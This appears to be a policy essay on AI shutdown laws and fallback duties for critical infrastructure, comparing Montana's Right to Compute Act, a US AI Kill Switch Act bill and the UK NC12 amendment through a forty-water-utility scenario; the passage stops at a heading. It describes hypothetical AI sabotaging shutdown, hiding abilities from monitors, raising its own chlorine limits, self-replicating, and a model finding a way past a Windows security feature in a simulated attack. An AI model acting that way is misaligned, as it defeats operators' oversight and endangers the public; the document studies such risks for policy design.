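Suppose forty water utilities each depend on an AI that fails one day in 1,000, and the region has five relief crews. If the failures are independent, more than five utilities will fail on the same day less than once in 100 million years. If all forty use one model, they fail together about once every three years, and 35 of them get no crew. Each utility fails equally often on average in both cases, so it can't tell them apart from its own record.

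PauseAI UK's example of such a failure is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which did not involve AI. One faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million computers, affecting airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services, among others. Engineers could trace the fault through the code and send out a correction. PauseAI UK argues that a learned model may have no explicit logic to trace, and that recovery could therefore take longer.

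A government can also cause the common failure. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, says the US Commerce Department used an export law in 2026 to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. In a parliamentary debate on 16 June, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, described the decision more narrowly, as withdrawing foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). On either account, a British utility that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it through a decision in which Britain had no say.

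Onwurah's larger complaint was that the British government does not know how dependent it is. The competition authority estimates that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of the public cloud market. Onwurah has asked parliamentary questions for seven years without getting a figure for the government's own reliance on them.

The same debate included an amendment to limit such dependence. It would have stopped a company that manages other firms' technology from serving so many customers in one sector that a single incident would seriously disrupt the country. Companies already over the limit would have had to give up customers, ending contracts if necessary. The amendment addresses the right problem but would probably not solve it for AI, because forty utilities could spread their business over four vendors, well within the limit, and all four could rent the same model.

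Financial regulators take a different approach and supervise the shared supplier. The Treasury designates critical third parties, and the Bank of England and two other regulators jointly oversee their services to banks. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the Treasury recently designated five more. The scheme is not specific to AI, but a water regulator could borrow its first step and find out which utilities depend on which model.

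### Montana's lost fallback rule

Of the legislative texts that deal with switching off AI, the one that came closest to solving the operator's problem was a Montana bill with a deregulatory purpose. Senator Daniel Zolnikov's SB 212 created a "right to compute", which makes it hard for the state to restrict the use of computers. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) also had a section on critical infrastructure "controlled in whole or in part" by AI. The deployer had three duties:

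- to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time
- to consider, when carrying out a full shutdown, the disruption that might result
- to adopt a risk policy with a fallback, so that the facility could keep running without the AI, and to review and test it every year

The version the Montana Legislature enacted contains none of these duties. The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires a deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system", and the policy must consider a recognised framework such as NIST's. A deployer that already has a plan under federal requirements has met this duty.

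NIST's framework recommends having a way to deactivate an AI system that misbehaves, so a utility that followed it closely would end up roughly following the original rule. But the Act only requires the utility to consider the framework. It also lets the utility start using the AI and work out the risks later, when backing out may already be expensive.

The enacted duty also covers less AI. It applies only to "critical" AI, meaning a system that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one, and the Act does not define "consequential". It excludes AI that performs a narrow procedural task. It also excludes tools that answer questions or make recommendations in natural language, if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. Almost any commercial chatbot has such a policy, so this exclusion probably covers the assistants that utilities are most likely to be using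 now.

The governor signed the Act on 16 April 2025, and it took effect immediately. *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, calls what remains "a pretty narrow safety requirement". The amendment may also make it harder to bring the old rule back. Under the Act, a restriction on computing must serve a compelling government interest. The original bill gave the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as an example of such an interest, but the final text replaced that example with having a risk policy. The list is open-ended, so a Montana regulator could still argue for a fallback requirement, but would have to meet a standard that MultiState describes as very difficult to satisfy.

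### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that supply the largest models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It covers a company that makes such a model available to others and, counting its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the model must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing at market cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, would update these definitions every year.

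Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down completely. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- the AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- conduct that neither the developer nor the operator intended kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
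- the AI hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the AI escapes control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The fourth item includes an AI that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or changes safety restrictions without permission. No one has to be hurt. An assistant that raised its own chlorine limit would count, while one that honestly recommended the wrong dose and made 60 people ill probably would not, because a mistake is not a goal. (The sponsors cite OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill, although the exclusion for structured testing might have covered it.)

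The Secretary could order the company to act after deciding that an incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and notify operators and users "to the extent practicable".

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

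Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. If they shared that equally, each would take in about $137 million a day, and the $20 million fine would be about a seventh of that. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

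The bill requires the Secretary, when writing the rules on shutdown capability, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The Secretary must also consider graduated steps, including moving a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But these requirements apply only to the rules. An emergency order only has to be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, which covers how dangerous the model is but not how much people need it, though a careful Secretary would weigh both anyway.

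In September the bill was still at a very early stage, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### NC12 and the British bill

Britain's version began as an amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. Under the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), regulations could give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run.

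The British Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has caused or contributed to the compromise of an essential network or information system, and that this has created a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure. Both the British minister and the American Secretary could therefore act before anyone was hurt. But the minister would need grounds to believe there was a catastrophic risk, while the Secretary could act over any covered incident, including disobedience that did no harm.

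Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before resuming. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days.

Eleven MPs from several parties backed the amendment, but the government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The Commons debated it in June and sent the bill to the Lords without it. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron had proposed it again in the Lords by 21 August. Their version also covers AI providers and adds prison terms of up to two years for breaking the rules.

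In September the government rejected the idea, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Under the clause, regulations "may" create the power, so even if Parliament had adopted it, a government that disliked the power could have chosen not to write the regulations.

Ministers chose to collect information instead. On 12 October they announced that they would look at protecting hospitals and utilities from AI risks and at reporting near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later they tabled an amendment on AI incidents. Further regulations and consultation will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

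MPs debated the revised bill in late November. Miller, whose company monitors its own AI agents, writes in the opinion piece *Cyber security* that the new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When Onwurah asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her.

The table compares the texts.

| | SB 212 as introduced | SB 212 as enacted | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
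|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Operators | Operators | Large AI developers | Data centre operators, plus AI providers in the Lords version |
| What they must have ready | A way to remove the AI and a fallback | A risk policy, written after deployment | A way to restrict or stop the model | Shutdown equipment and a secure line to government |
| Tests | Every year | None | None specified | Regular exercises |
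| Who can order a shutdown | Nobody | Nobody | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State |
| Duty to keep the service running | Yes | No | No | No |
| Position in early December 2026 | Replaced before passage | In force | Introduced, not passed | Left out by the Commons, opposed by the government |

### One order, forty water utilities

Suppose forty water utilities use the same assistant, which a vendor built on a large developer's model running in a data centre. The assistant adjusts the chlorine pumps itself at ten utilities and only advises at the other thirty. Eight of the utilities can no longer run without it. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, officials learn that the assistant has raised its own dose limits at two plants, and they want to switch it off everywhere.

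Under Montana's enacted law, nobody can give that order. The ten utilities that let AI control their plants may have a risk policy, if the AI counts as critical. The other thirty probably don't have to do anything, because their assistant answers questions in natural language. The bill as introduced would have required the ten to keep a tested fallback. It might not have required this of the thirty, since a plant that takes advice from AI is arguably not "controlled" by it. Some of the eight utilities that can't cope without the AI might be among those thirty.

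Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the change to the dose limits is a covered incident, and the Secretary orders the developer to stop the model. The bill also allows an order aimed at one pattern of use, such as pump control, which would do less harm. The developer tells its customers, but its customer is the vendor. The developer may not know that the forty utilities exist, so they may not learn of the order until their screens go blank.

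The developer has until Sunday evening to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary has until the next Friday evening to reply. The eight towns' tanks run out on Saturday evening, six days before the Secretary's deadline. The towns' utilities cannot ask for reconsideration themselves, because only the company that receives the order can.

Under NC12, the minister can direct the data centre to stop the AI system only after deciding that two altered dose limits make large-scale disruption reasonably likely. Shutting down the whole data centre would also cut off every unrelated customer, which might include a hospital. If the model runs abroad, there may be no British data centre to direct, which is a good reason for the Lords version to cover AI providers as well.

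| | Montana's enacted law | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12, Lords version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nothing | Stop the model, keep records, notify users, confirm | Comply with the direction if it counts as an AI provider |
| Vendor | Nothing | Nothing, unless it earns $500 million from the model | Comply with the direction if it counts as an AI provider |
| Data centre | Nothing | Nothing | Shut down, then complete a review before resuming |
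| Ten utilities with AI control | A risk policy, if the AI is "critical" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Thirty utilities with AI advice | Probably nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

In all three cases, the eight utilities could legally reach Friday evening without a working alternative. Two of the texts would give a government the power to cause an outage in eight towns, and none would require anyone to prevent it.

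### The case for emergency powers

Somebody still has to be able to stop a dangerous model. A utility sees only its own plant and may mistake one strange chemical dose for a sensor fault. An official who hears of strange doses at two utilities on the same evening has reason to suspect the model. The developer could act on the same information, but it would lose revenue and be admitting a serious fault.

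Governments will also intervene even without a suitable law. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against the Anthropic models. A dedicated law can at least set conditions, require reports to legislators and give the company a right of appeal. Lord Clement-Jones made a similar point when he called the British power a "democratically accountable" way to halt a runaway system.

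Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the US bill, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", because customers will trust AI sooner if someone can stop it. That may be true, but utilities that trust the national switch may see less need for a fallback of their own, and would then suffer more when someone used the switch.

### The case against them

Cutting off the faulty model would remove the danger it poses to the forty utilities, because it is acting through their own pumps. It would do little against attacks from abroad. The British government argues that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, and Daniel Kokotajlo agrees that switching off access would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent AI built in the United States.

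Misuse is a more serious objection here. A minister could threaten a company with a shutdown to win an unrelated concession. Under the US bill, the official who issued the order would also decide whether to reconsider it, and could refuse by doing nothing. NC12 has stronger checks, because Parliament would hear the reasons within a week and the High Court could cancel enforcement measures or award compensation. Neither text gives the utilities' customers a say. Smith (2026) raises a similar worry in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, saying the information clause that the government preferred would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

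A switch also gives attackers a target. If a secure line can turn off the AI at forty utilities, an attacker can do the same by taking over the line or faking a convincing incident. One MP told the Commons that Norway and Denmark had found remote kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. False alarms by honest officials would be more common than attacks, and they do far more harm where plants have no fallback.

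If a developer publishes a model's weights, a utility can download them and run the model on its own server, where the developer cannot stop it. The US bill requires the Secretary to take account of how weights are released when updating the definitions, but that doesn't give anyone outside the utility a way to turn the model off. Running the model itself benefits the utility, because nobody else can suddenly withdraw it. But only the utility can turn the model off, so a rule that binds only developers and data centres would not get it shut down.

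More capable agents might also be harder to stop because they could copy themselves elsewhere. PauseAI UK cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models' success rate at self-replication tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. These results are a reason to keep AI off networks from which it could copy itself, although they don't show that a model would copy itself out of a waterworks.

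Finally, a switch does not reduce dependence on AI suppliers. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. Buying British AI would protect utilities from a decision in Washington, but not from a fault in a British model they all used.

### A duty to keep the service running

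PauseAI UK's proposal would fill the gap that the hypothetical order exposes. Its draft clause, written for the January 2026 version of the British bill, would require providers of essential services to identify which functions must continue and to be able to run them in a reduced form without the AI. Providers would also have to be able to disable or isolate the AI, whether by choice or when a regulator directs them to. They would test both abilities periodically and report the results to the regulator. The proposal is close to Montana's original rule but adds a regulator to check the results.

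Clause 43 of the bill already included a power for the minister to direct a regulated company to disable equipment for reasons of national security. PauseAI UK points out that nothing required the company to be able to do so, or to be able to keep operating afterwards. The minister would also have to consult the company first where practicable, and could skip this only if consulting would harm national security. An urgent fault unrelated to national security would not be grounds for skipping it.

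The group's wish to pause AI development doesn't weaken the argument, because a utility that welcomes AI needs a fallback just as much. But the group's draft covers "autonomous or adaptive" systems, and a utility could claim that an assistant that only gives advice is neither, even if its engineers can no longer manage without it. A better test would be whether the service depends on the AI.

The draft also doesn't say how long the reduced service must last, so a plant could pass by running without AI for an hour. Under the US bill, a company might wait a week for an answer to its petition, and NC12 would keep a data centre closed until it had finished its review, however long that took. A fallback that lasts less than a week would therefore be too short for the orders legislators have been proposing. A second AI product also shouldn't count as the fallback unless the utility has checked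 that it runs on a different model.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement published on 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. He plans to pursue this through Britain's presidency of the G20. Days later, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds warned that Britain could lose access to the best models if it forced rules on AI developers, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

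Reynolds's warning is reasonable for laws such as NC12, but a fallback duty would bind the waterworks and place no obligation on a developer in California. Britain could adopt it without waiting for the G20. For a water company, permanent human control means having enough people on every shift who can still run the plant.

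## How can a rule keep up with changing capabilities?

Some rules, such as a duty to have enough people who can run a waterworks by hand, will mean the same thing in 2036 as they do now, whatever AI can do by then. Rules about which models are powerful, which tests are adequate or which uses are dangerous go out of date much faster. Legislators have tried several ways of revising these rules without passing a new law each time.

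### Who can change the rule

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would weigh the cost to small businesses, what the models can do and how companies deploy them. The $100 million computing threshold could therefore fall as training gets cheaper. But the bill provides for no such update to its definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could change that definition if it left out a common kind of failure, such as an honest mistake about a chlorine dose.

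Montana relies on revisions by somebody else. Under the Montana Code Annotated, an operator's risk policy can follow the "latest version" of NIST's risk management framework, so each update from NIST changes the reference without a vote in Montana. The legislature gives up some control in exchange, since NIST could weaken the framework as easily as strengthen it. And nothing obliges a utility to rewrite a 2026 policy when a new version appears in 2028. (The Montana text also cites "ISO/IEC 4200" as an alternative. The international standard on managing AI is number 42001, so this looks like a misprint.)

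Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add, modify or delete high-risk uses in Annex III without new legislation. The Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight areas already on the list and is at least as risky as the uses there. It can delete a use only if the use no longer poses a high risk and removing it would not reduce overall protection. Adding a new area requires ordinary legislation.

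The AI Act also sets dates for reviews, and the European Commission's *Article 112* page lists them. The Commission checks the list every year. It must consider new areas by August 2028 and review the whole Act by August 2029, then repeat both every four years.

The European Commission left the list unchanged after its first yearly check. Several respondents to a 2025 consultation wanted the infrastructure category to include systems that keep a service reliable, not only safety components, according to the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). That change might have covered the grid forecasts that the draft guidelines exclude. The Commission decided instead to monitor how widely operators use such systems and what harm results. Many member states reasonably thought it was too early to amend rules that did not yet apply.

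The evidence was a bigger problem. The Commission relied mainly on a database that collects AI incidents from public sources, mostly news reports. It looked at 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, so the newest were almost a year old when the report came out on 20 May 2026. The Commission found a probable gap in the rules on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, a subject that newspapers cover, but few newspapers will report near misses in infrastructure, such as a wrong chlorine dose that an engineer corrected in time.

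A sunset clause ends a rule or a power on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Article 97 of the EU's AI Act contains a weak version. It gives the Commission the power to amend the list for five years from 1 August 2024, and that power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If either objected, the list would stay in force but the Commission could no longer update it, which is nearly the opposite of the usual purpose of a sunset clause.

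| Device | Text | When it operates | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency redefines terms | AI Kill Switch Act | Within 90 days, then yearly | Old definitions continue |
| Reference to latest standard | Montana | When NIST revises its framework | Old version continues |
| Power to amend a list | AI Act, Article 7 | Any time, with a yearly check | Old list continues |
| Fixed review date | AI Act, Article 112 | 2028 and 2029, then every four years | Old law continues |
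| Sunset | AI Act, Article 97 | 2029 | The power renews itself |

### How much can change between reviews?

The January 2026 version of Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill required the minister to report on how the law was working at least every five years. PauseAI UK told MPs that this was too slow, citing a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete by itself was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the length would grow about 180-fold in five years. The group proposed a report at least every two years, over which the length would grow 8-fold.

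AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two models it tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than the new trend. Lyptus Research separately estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become between two reviews.

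| Time between reviews | Doubling every 8 months | Every 5.7 months | Every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 180 | 1,500 | 7,000 |
| Two years | 8 | 19 | 34 |
| One year | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Six months | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

At the faster rate, tasks become eight times longer in about 14 months. By May, a regulator who had accepted PauseAI UK's reasoning in January would have had to ask for a review roughly every year.

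AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Growth of 180 times would increase that to 48 hours, and growth of 7,000 times to nearly a year of full-time work. The five-year row is not a forecast, because leaving a single model out of AISI's data can move the doubling time anywhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which puts five-year growth between about 4,000 and 25,000 times.

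Over six months (bottom row), the three estimates give growth of between 1.7 and 2.4 times, so people who disagree strongly about AI progress would still expect similar models at the next review. Frequent reviews therefore make the choice of forecast much less important.

### Hacking tests and chlorine pumps

The AISI measure is a poor guide to the risk inside a plant. Its tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, and the institute's larger simulated attacks take place on small networks without active defences. AISI says the evidence does not show how the models would perform against defended, real-world systems. The measure also does not cover whether a model gives good advice about chlorine, or whether a tired engineer will accept bad advice.

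The measure has also nearly reached its limit. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI capped how much text the model could process on each. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate the measure. A law that used the measure as a threshold would need new tests within a year or so, and AISI is already building harder ones.

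The measure is relevant to software safeguards, such as the gateway that checks the AI's commands, but not to physical limits, such as the size of the pump. The danger can also grow while test scores stay flat, for example if ten more utilities connect the same assistant to their pumps.

### Choosing a review trigger

PauseAI UK would add a capability trigger to its two-year reporting cycle. Within a year of the provision taking effect, the minister would publish criteria for deciding when advances in AI justify an early report. If AISI or the minister found that AI had met the criteria, the minister would have 12 months to publish that report. Each report would also have to consider whether the criteria were still suitable.

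This is better than waiting five years, but still slow. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the tasks could become almost six times longer between the trigger and the report, and the report would change nothing until ministers or Parliament acted on it. The government would also write the criteria, so a minister who wanted to avoid early reports could set them very high.

Xavier suggests that the appearance of a particular ability or pattern of incidents should automatically trigger stricter access controls, more human oversight, an independent review or a suspension. Public bodies would also review their AI every three or six months, looking at near misses, model updates and changes in how much the AI does alone. The framework draws on reports and earlier research and has not been tested in practice.

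For a waterworks, events in the plant are probably better triggers than scores in a laboratory. A regulator might fix these in advance:

| Trigger | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | The AI only advises until the utility has repeated its tests |
| Too few staff can dose by hand to cover every shift | The utility may not give the AI any more authority |
| Staff miss too many deliberately planted errors | Every recommendation needs a laboratory check |
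| Another utility reports a dangerous error by the same model | The AI only advises until the regulator has looked at the case |

A rule should respond to a new version of a model even when the name stays the same. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, and in three of ten attempts it completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. A rule triggered only by new product releases would not have covered this version.

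The rule must define "too many" errors with a number, and any number involves a trade-off. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a utility plants 300 wrong recommendations over 100 days, and that the regulator accepts staff missing 1% of them. The table shows the chance that the trigger will fire during those 100 days.

| Share of errors that staff really miss | Trigger at 4 missed errors | Trigger at 6 missed errors |
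|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 8% |
| 2% | 85% | 56% |
| 5% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With a trigger at six, the regulator would overlook a doubling of the miss rate almost half the time. With a trigger at four, it would usually notice the doubling, but it would also restrict a plant with nothing wrong in about one period in three. If the automatic response is only an extra laboratory check, false alarms do little harm and four is the better choice. If the response is to switch the AI off for months, the regulator would need more planted errors before it could set a sensible threshold.

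Utilities can also game such triggers. A manager who knows that six misses will bring new restrictions may plant easier errors. A rule that counts how often staff overrule the AI gives staff a reason to overrule it less. This is a reason to have several triggers, including at least one the utility doesn't control, and to keep a fixed review date in case they all fail.

### Learning from near misses

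Regulators need evidence to revise rules, and near misses provide far more of it than disasters do. Nuclear regulators have long understood this. In 2024 an American nuclear plant had to notify the NRC because a secondary containment building had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives this example and describes how earlier incidents changed the rules. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the NRC began research that led to new fire rules in 1980. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it placed at least two inspectors at every plant.

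British reporting rules would miss AI failures that staff catch in time. The rules judge an incident's significance by its effects, such as the number of users affected and how long the disruption lasted. If an engineer stops a wrong dose that an AI recommended, nobody is affected, and other utilities with the same model may never hear of it. PauseAI UK would also count kinds of failure new to the sector, including those that staff prevented. The national cyber response team would have 72 hours to pass the technical details to AISI, which could look for patterns across sectors. Regulators would keep a shared list of known failures so that a utility could tell whether a failure was new.

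Ortega proposes a clearer test for which events companies must report. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", similar to a nuclear safety case, arguing that the system does not pose specified dangers. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. The developer would have 24 hours to report it, and a government agency could then investigate the cause and order all relevant developers to change their procedures. Ortega contrasts this with the OECD's definition of a serious hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, which leaves staff to guess during an emergency whether an event qualifies.

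The proposal covers developers and extreme threats, but the definition would work well for a water utility. Suppose the utility's safety case claims that its engineers catch 99% of the assistant's errors. If they catch only 90% in a drill, the claim is weaker and the utility has something to report, even though the water stayed safe.

Ortega admits that the definition gives companies an incentive to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims. That would probably work for a handful of developers, but doing the same for thousands of utilities would take far more officials.

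### Deadlines that agencies miss

CIRCIA, the US cyber incident reporting law signed on 15 March 2022, shows how long writing a rule can take. It gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024, then missed the October 2025 deadline and two later targets. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the White House was still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, almost five years after the law (National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026)).

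Part of the delay comes from the law's breadth. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026), and industry complained about the scope, the cost and the overlap with other reporting duties. EDUCAUSE's *CISA Announces Town Hall Meetings on CIRCIA Regulations* also cited staff cuts and a partial government shutdown among its reasons for doubting that the agency would meet its May 2026 target.

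Even when the rule takes effect, it will provide little evidence about operators' own AI. According to National Law Review, an incident is reportable only if it actually endangers an information system or its data "without lawful authority" and has substantial effects. An authorised assistant recommending a wrong dose is therefore not reportable, and neither is a near miss, because it has no substantial effects.

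The Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 10 June 2026, would also require CISA to update the security plans for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors every two years. The first updates would be due within nine months, according to *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026), or within a year, according to *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). In each plan, CISA would have to consider threats such as AI-enhanced cyberattacks, deepfakes and weaknesses in the AI supply chain.

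A 2024 presidential memorandum already required the two-year cycle, but agencies have not kept to it, and some of the plans are more than ten years old. A statute is harder to ignore, and Congress would notice a missing plan because CISA would have to send it each one within a month of finishing it. But Warner's office mentions neither a penalty for lateness nor a capability trigger. The plans also deal mostly with attacks on infrastructure, so they would only indirectly affect what a utility may let its AI do. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

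More reporting would worsen the staff shortage. If one in 100 of the 316,000 organisations reported a near miss each year and an analyst spent a day on each, the agency would need about 14 analysts. If every organisation reported one, it would need about 1,400. An agency would have to choose which reports to investigate, as Ortega's proposal allows. In the EU, the Commission must examine whether national authorities have enough money and staff, but its first report on this is not due until August 2028, eight months after the high-risk duties start.

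A regulator that expects to be short of staff should pay most attention to what happens when a review is late. All the devices in the first table leave the old rule in place during a delay, whereas an expiring permission ends unless someone renews it. If a waterworks may let AI control its chlorine pump for two years and nobody renews the permission, the AI goes back to only giving advice. This gives the utility a strong reason to submit its evidence early. The regulator could still cause trouble by ignoring good evidence, so this approach is fair only if the plant can easily run without AI control, which it should be able to do anyway.

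### Stability

Companies dislike rules that change often, with good reason. A utility may expect a control room to last 20 years. If the rules could change every year, it might put off buying both the AI and the equipment that makes it safer. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a vendor could have shutdown duties one year and none the next, and its customers would have to keep track of the changes.

The objection to changing rules is strongest when nobody can foresee the change. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems only in the month before they were due to start, which was awkward for companies that had prepared on time. Utilities can plan more easily if the regulator publishes in advance what would trigger a change and what the new rule would be.

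Regulators can also leave the expensive requirements unchanged, since a relay that cuts power to the pump, or a duty to run without AI, should rarely need revision. The AI's permissions, such as how far it may change the dose without human approval, are mostly software settings and cost little to change.

### Reviews that loosen a rule

A review can relax AI rules as well as tighten them, though people who ask for frequent reviews usually expect stricter rules. The Commission can delete uses from the high-risk list, and the American Secretary could raise the thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act. Relaxing a rule is often good. For example, if a hundred waterworks pooled their records and found that the AI made hardly any errors, a limit on its authority might be doing more harm than good.

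If a regulator tightens a rule needlessly, utilities lose some benefit until the next review, but if it wrongly drops the duty to run without AI, the staff with the skills to do so may be gone by then.

Loosening a rule should require stronger evidence than tightening it. The EU does nearly the opposite for new uses of AI in infrastructure. The Commission says that it needs a "demonstrable and comparable risk" to add a use to its list of high-risk uses, and that novelty or public concern is not enough. This protects companies from rules made in panic, but it puts the burden of proof on those who want a restriction at a time when hardly anyone has to report near misses. A water regulator could instead lift a limit at the plants it oversees only after a year of successful drills, and restore it after one failure.

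## What do restrictions cost, and who bears the cost?

When a regulator extends a limit on AI by a year, infrastructure operators go without the work the AI would have done. The size of this loss should affect how strict the limit is, but there are few reliable measurements of AI's value to power grids or water systems.

### What the measurements cover

Argonne and other US national laboratories have built a specialised model, not a frontier AI system, that works through the possible states of a power grid. In demonstration projects it did computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, an Argonne manager said in MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). How much time a utility would save depends on how much of its work is computation. If a connection study takes two weeks of computation and eight weeks of collecting data, checking results and talking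 to the customer, computing 4,000 times faster saves just under two of the ten weeks.

Utilities have used predictive maintenance for much longer, but the savings in the cyber agencies' joint guidance belong to a fictional operator.

The clearest example of what restrictions on frontier AI could prevent comes from security. In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to recreate cyberattacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports PNNL's estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks. The figure is only an estimate, made by the laboratory that did the work. Speed matters because defenders can replay an attack after each change to see whether the change worked. During one run, a tool for getting past a Windows security feature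 failed, and Claude found another way past it. This ability to get around obstacles is useful for simulating attacks, but it would be worrying in an assistant connected to a real pump.

| Task | Kind of AI | Reported gain | Would a ban on AI control of equipment prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing grid states | Specialised grid model | 4,000 times faster | No |
| Preparing data for Duke Energy's connection studies | AI agents | Hours instead of about two weeks | No |
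| Recreating attacks on a simulated water plant | Frontier AI | Three hours instead of several weeks | No |

All of these gains come from work away from live equipment. A rule that keeps AI from controlling pumps and breakers would preserve them, while a sector-wide ban on frontier AI would eliminate at least the last one. Nobody can say what utilities lose by keeping frontier models off the controls, because the utilities that publicise their projects still keep a person between the model and the controls.

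### Attackers don't need permission

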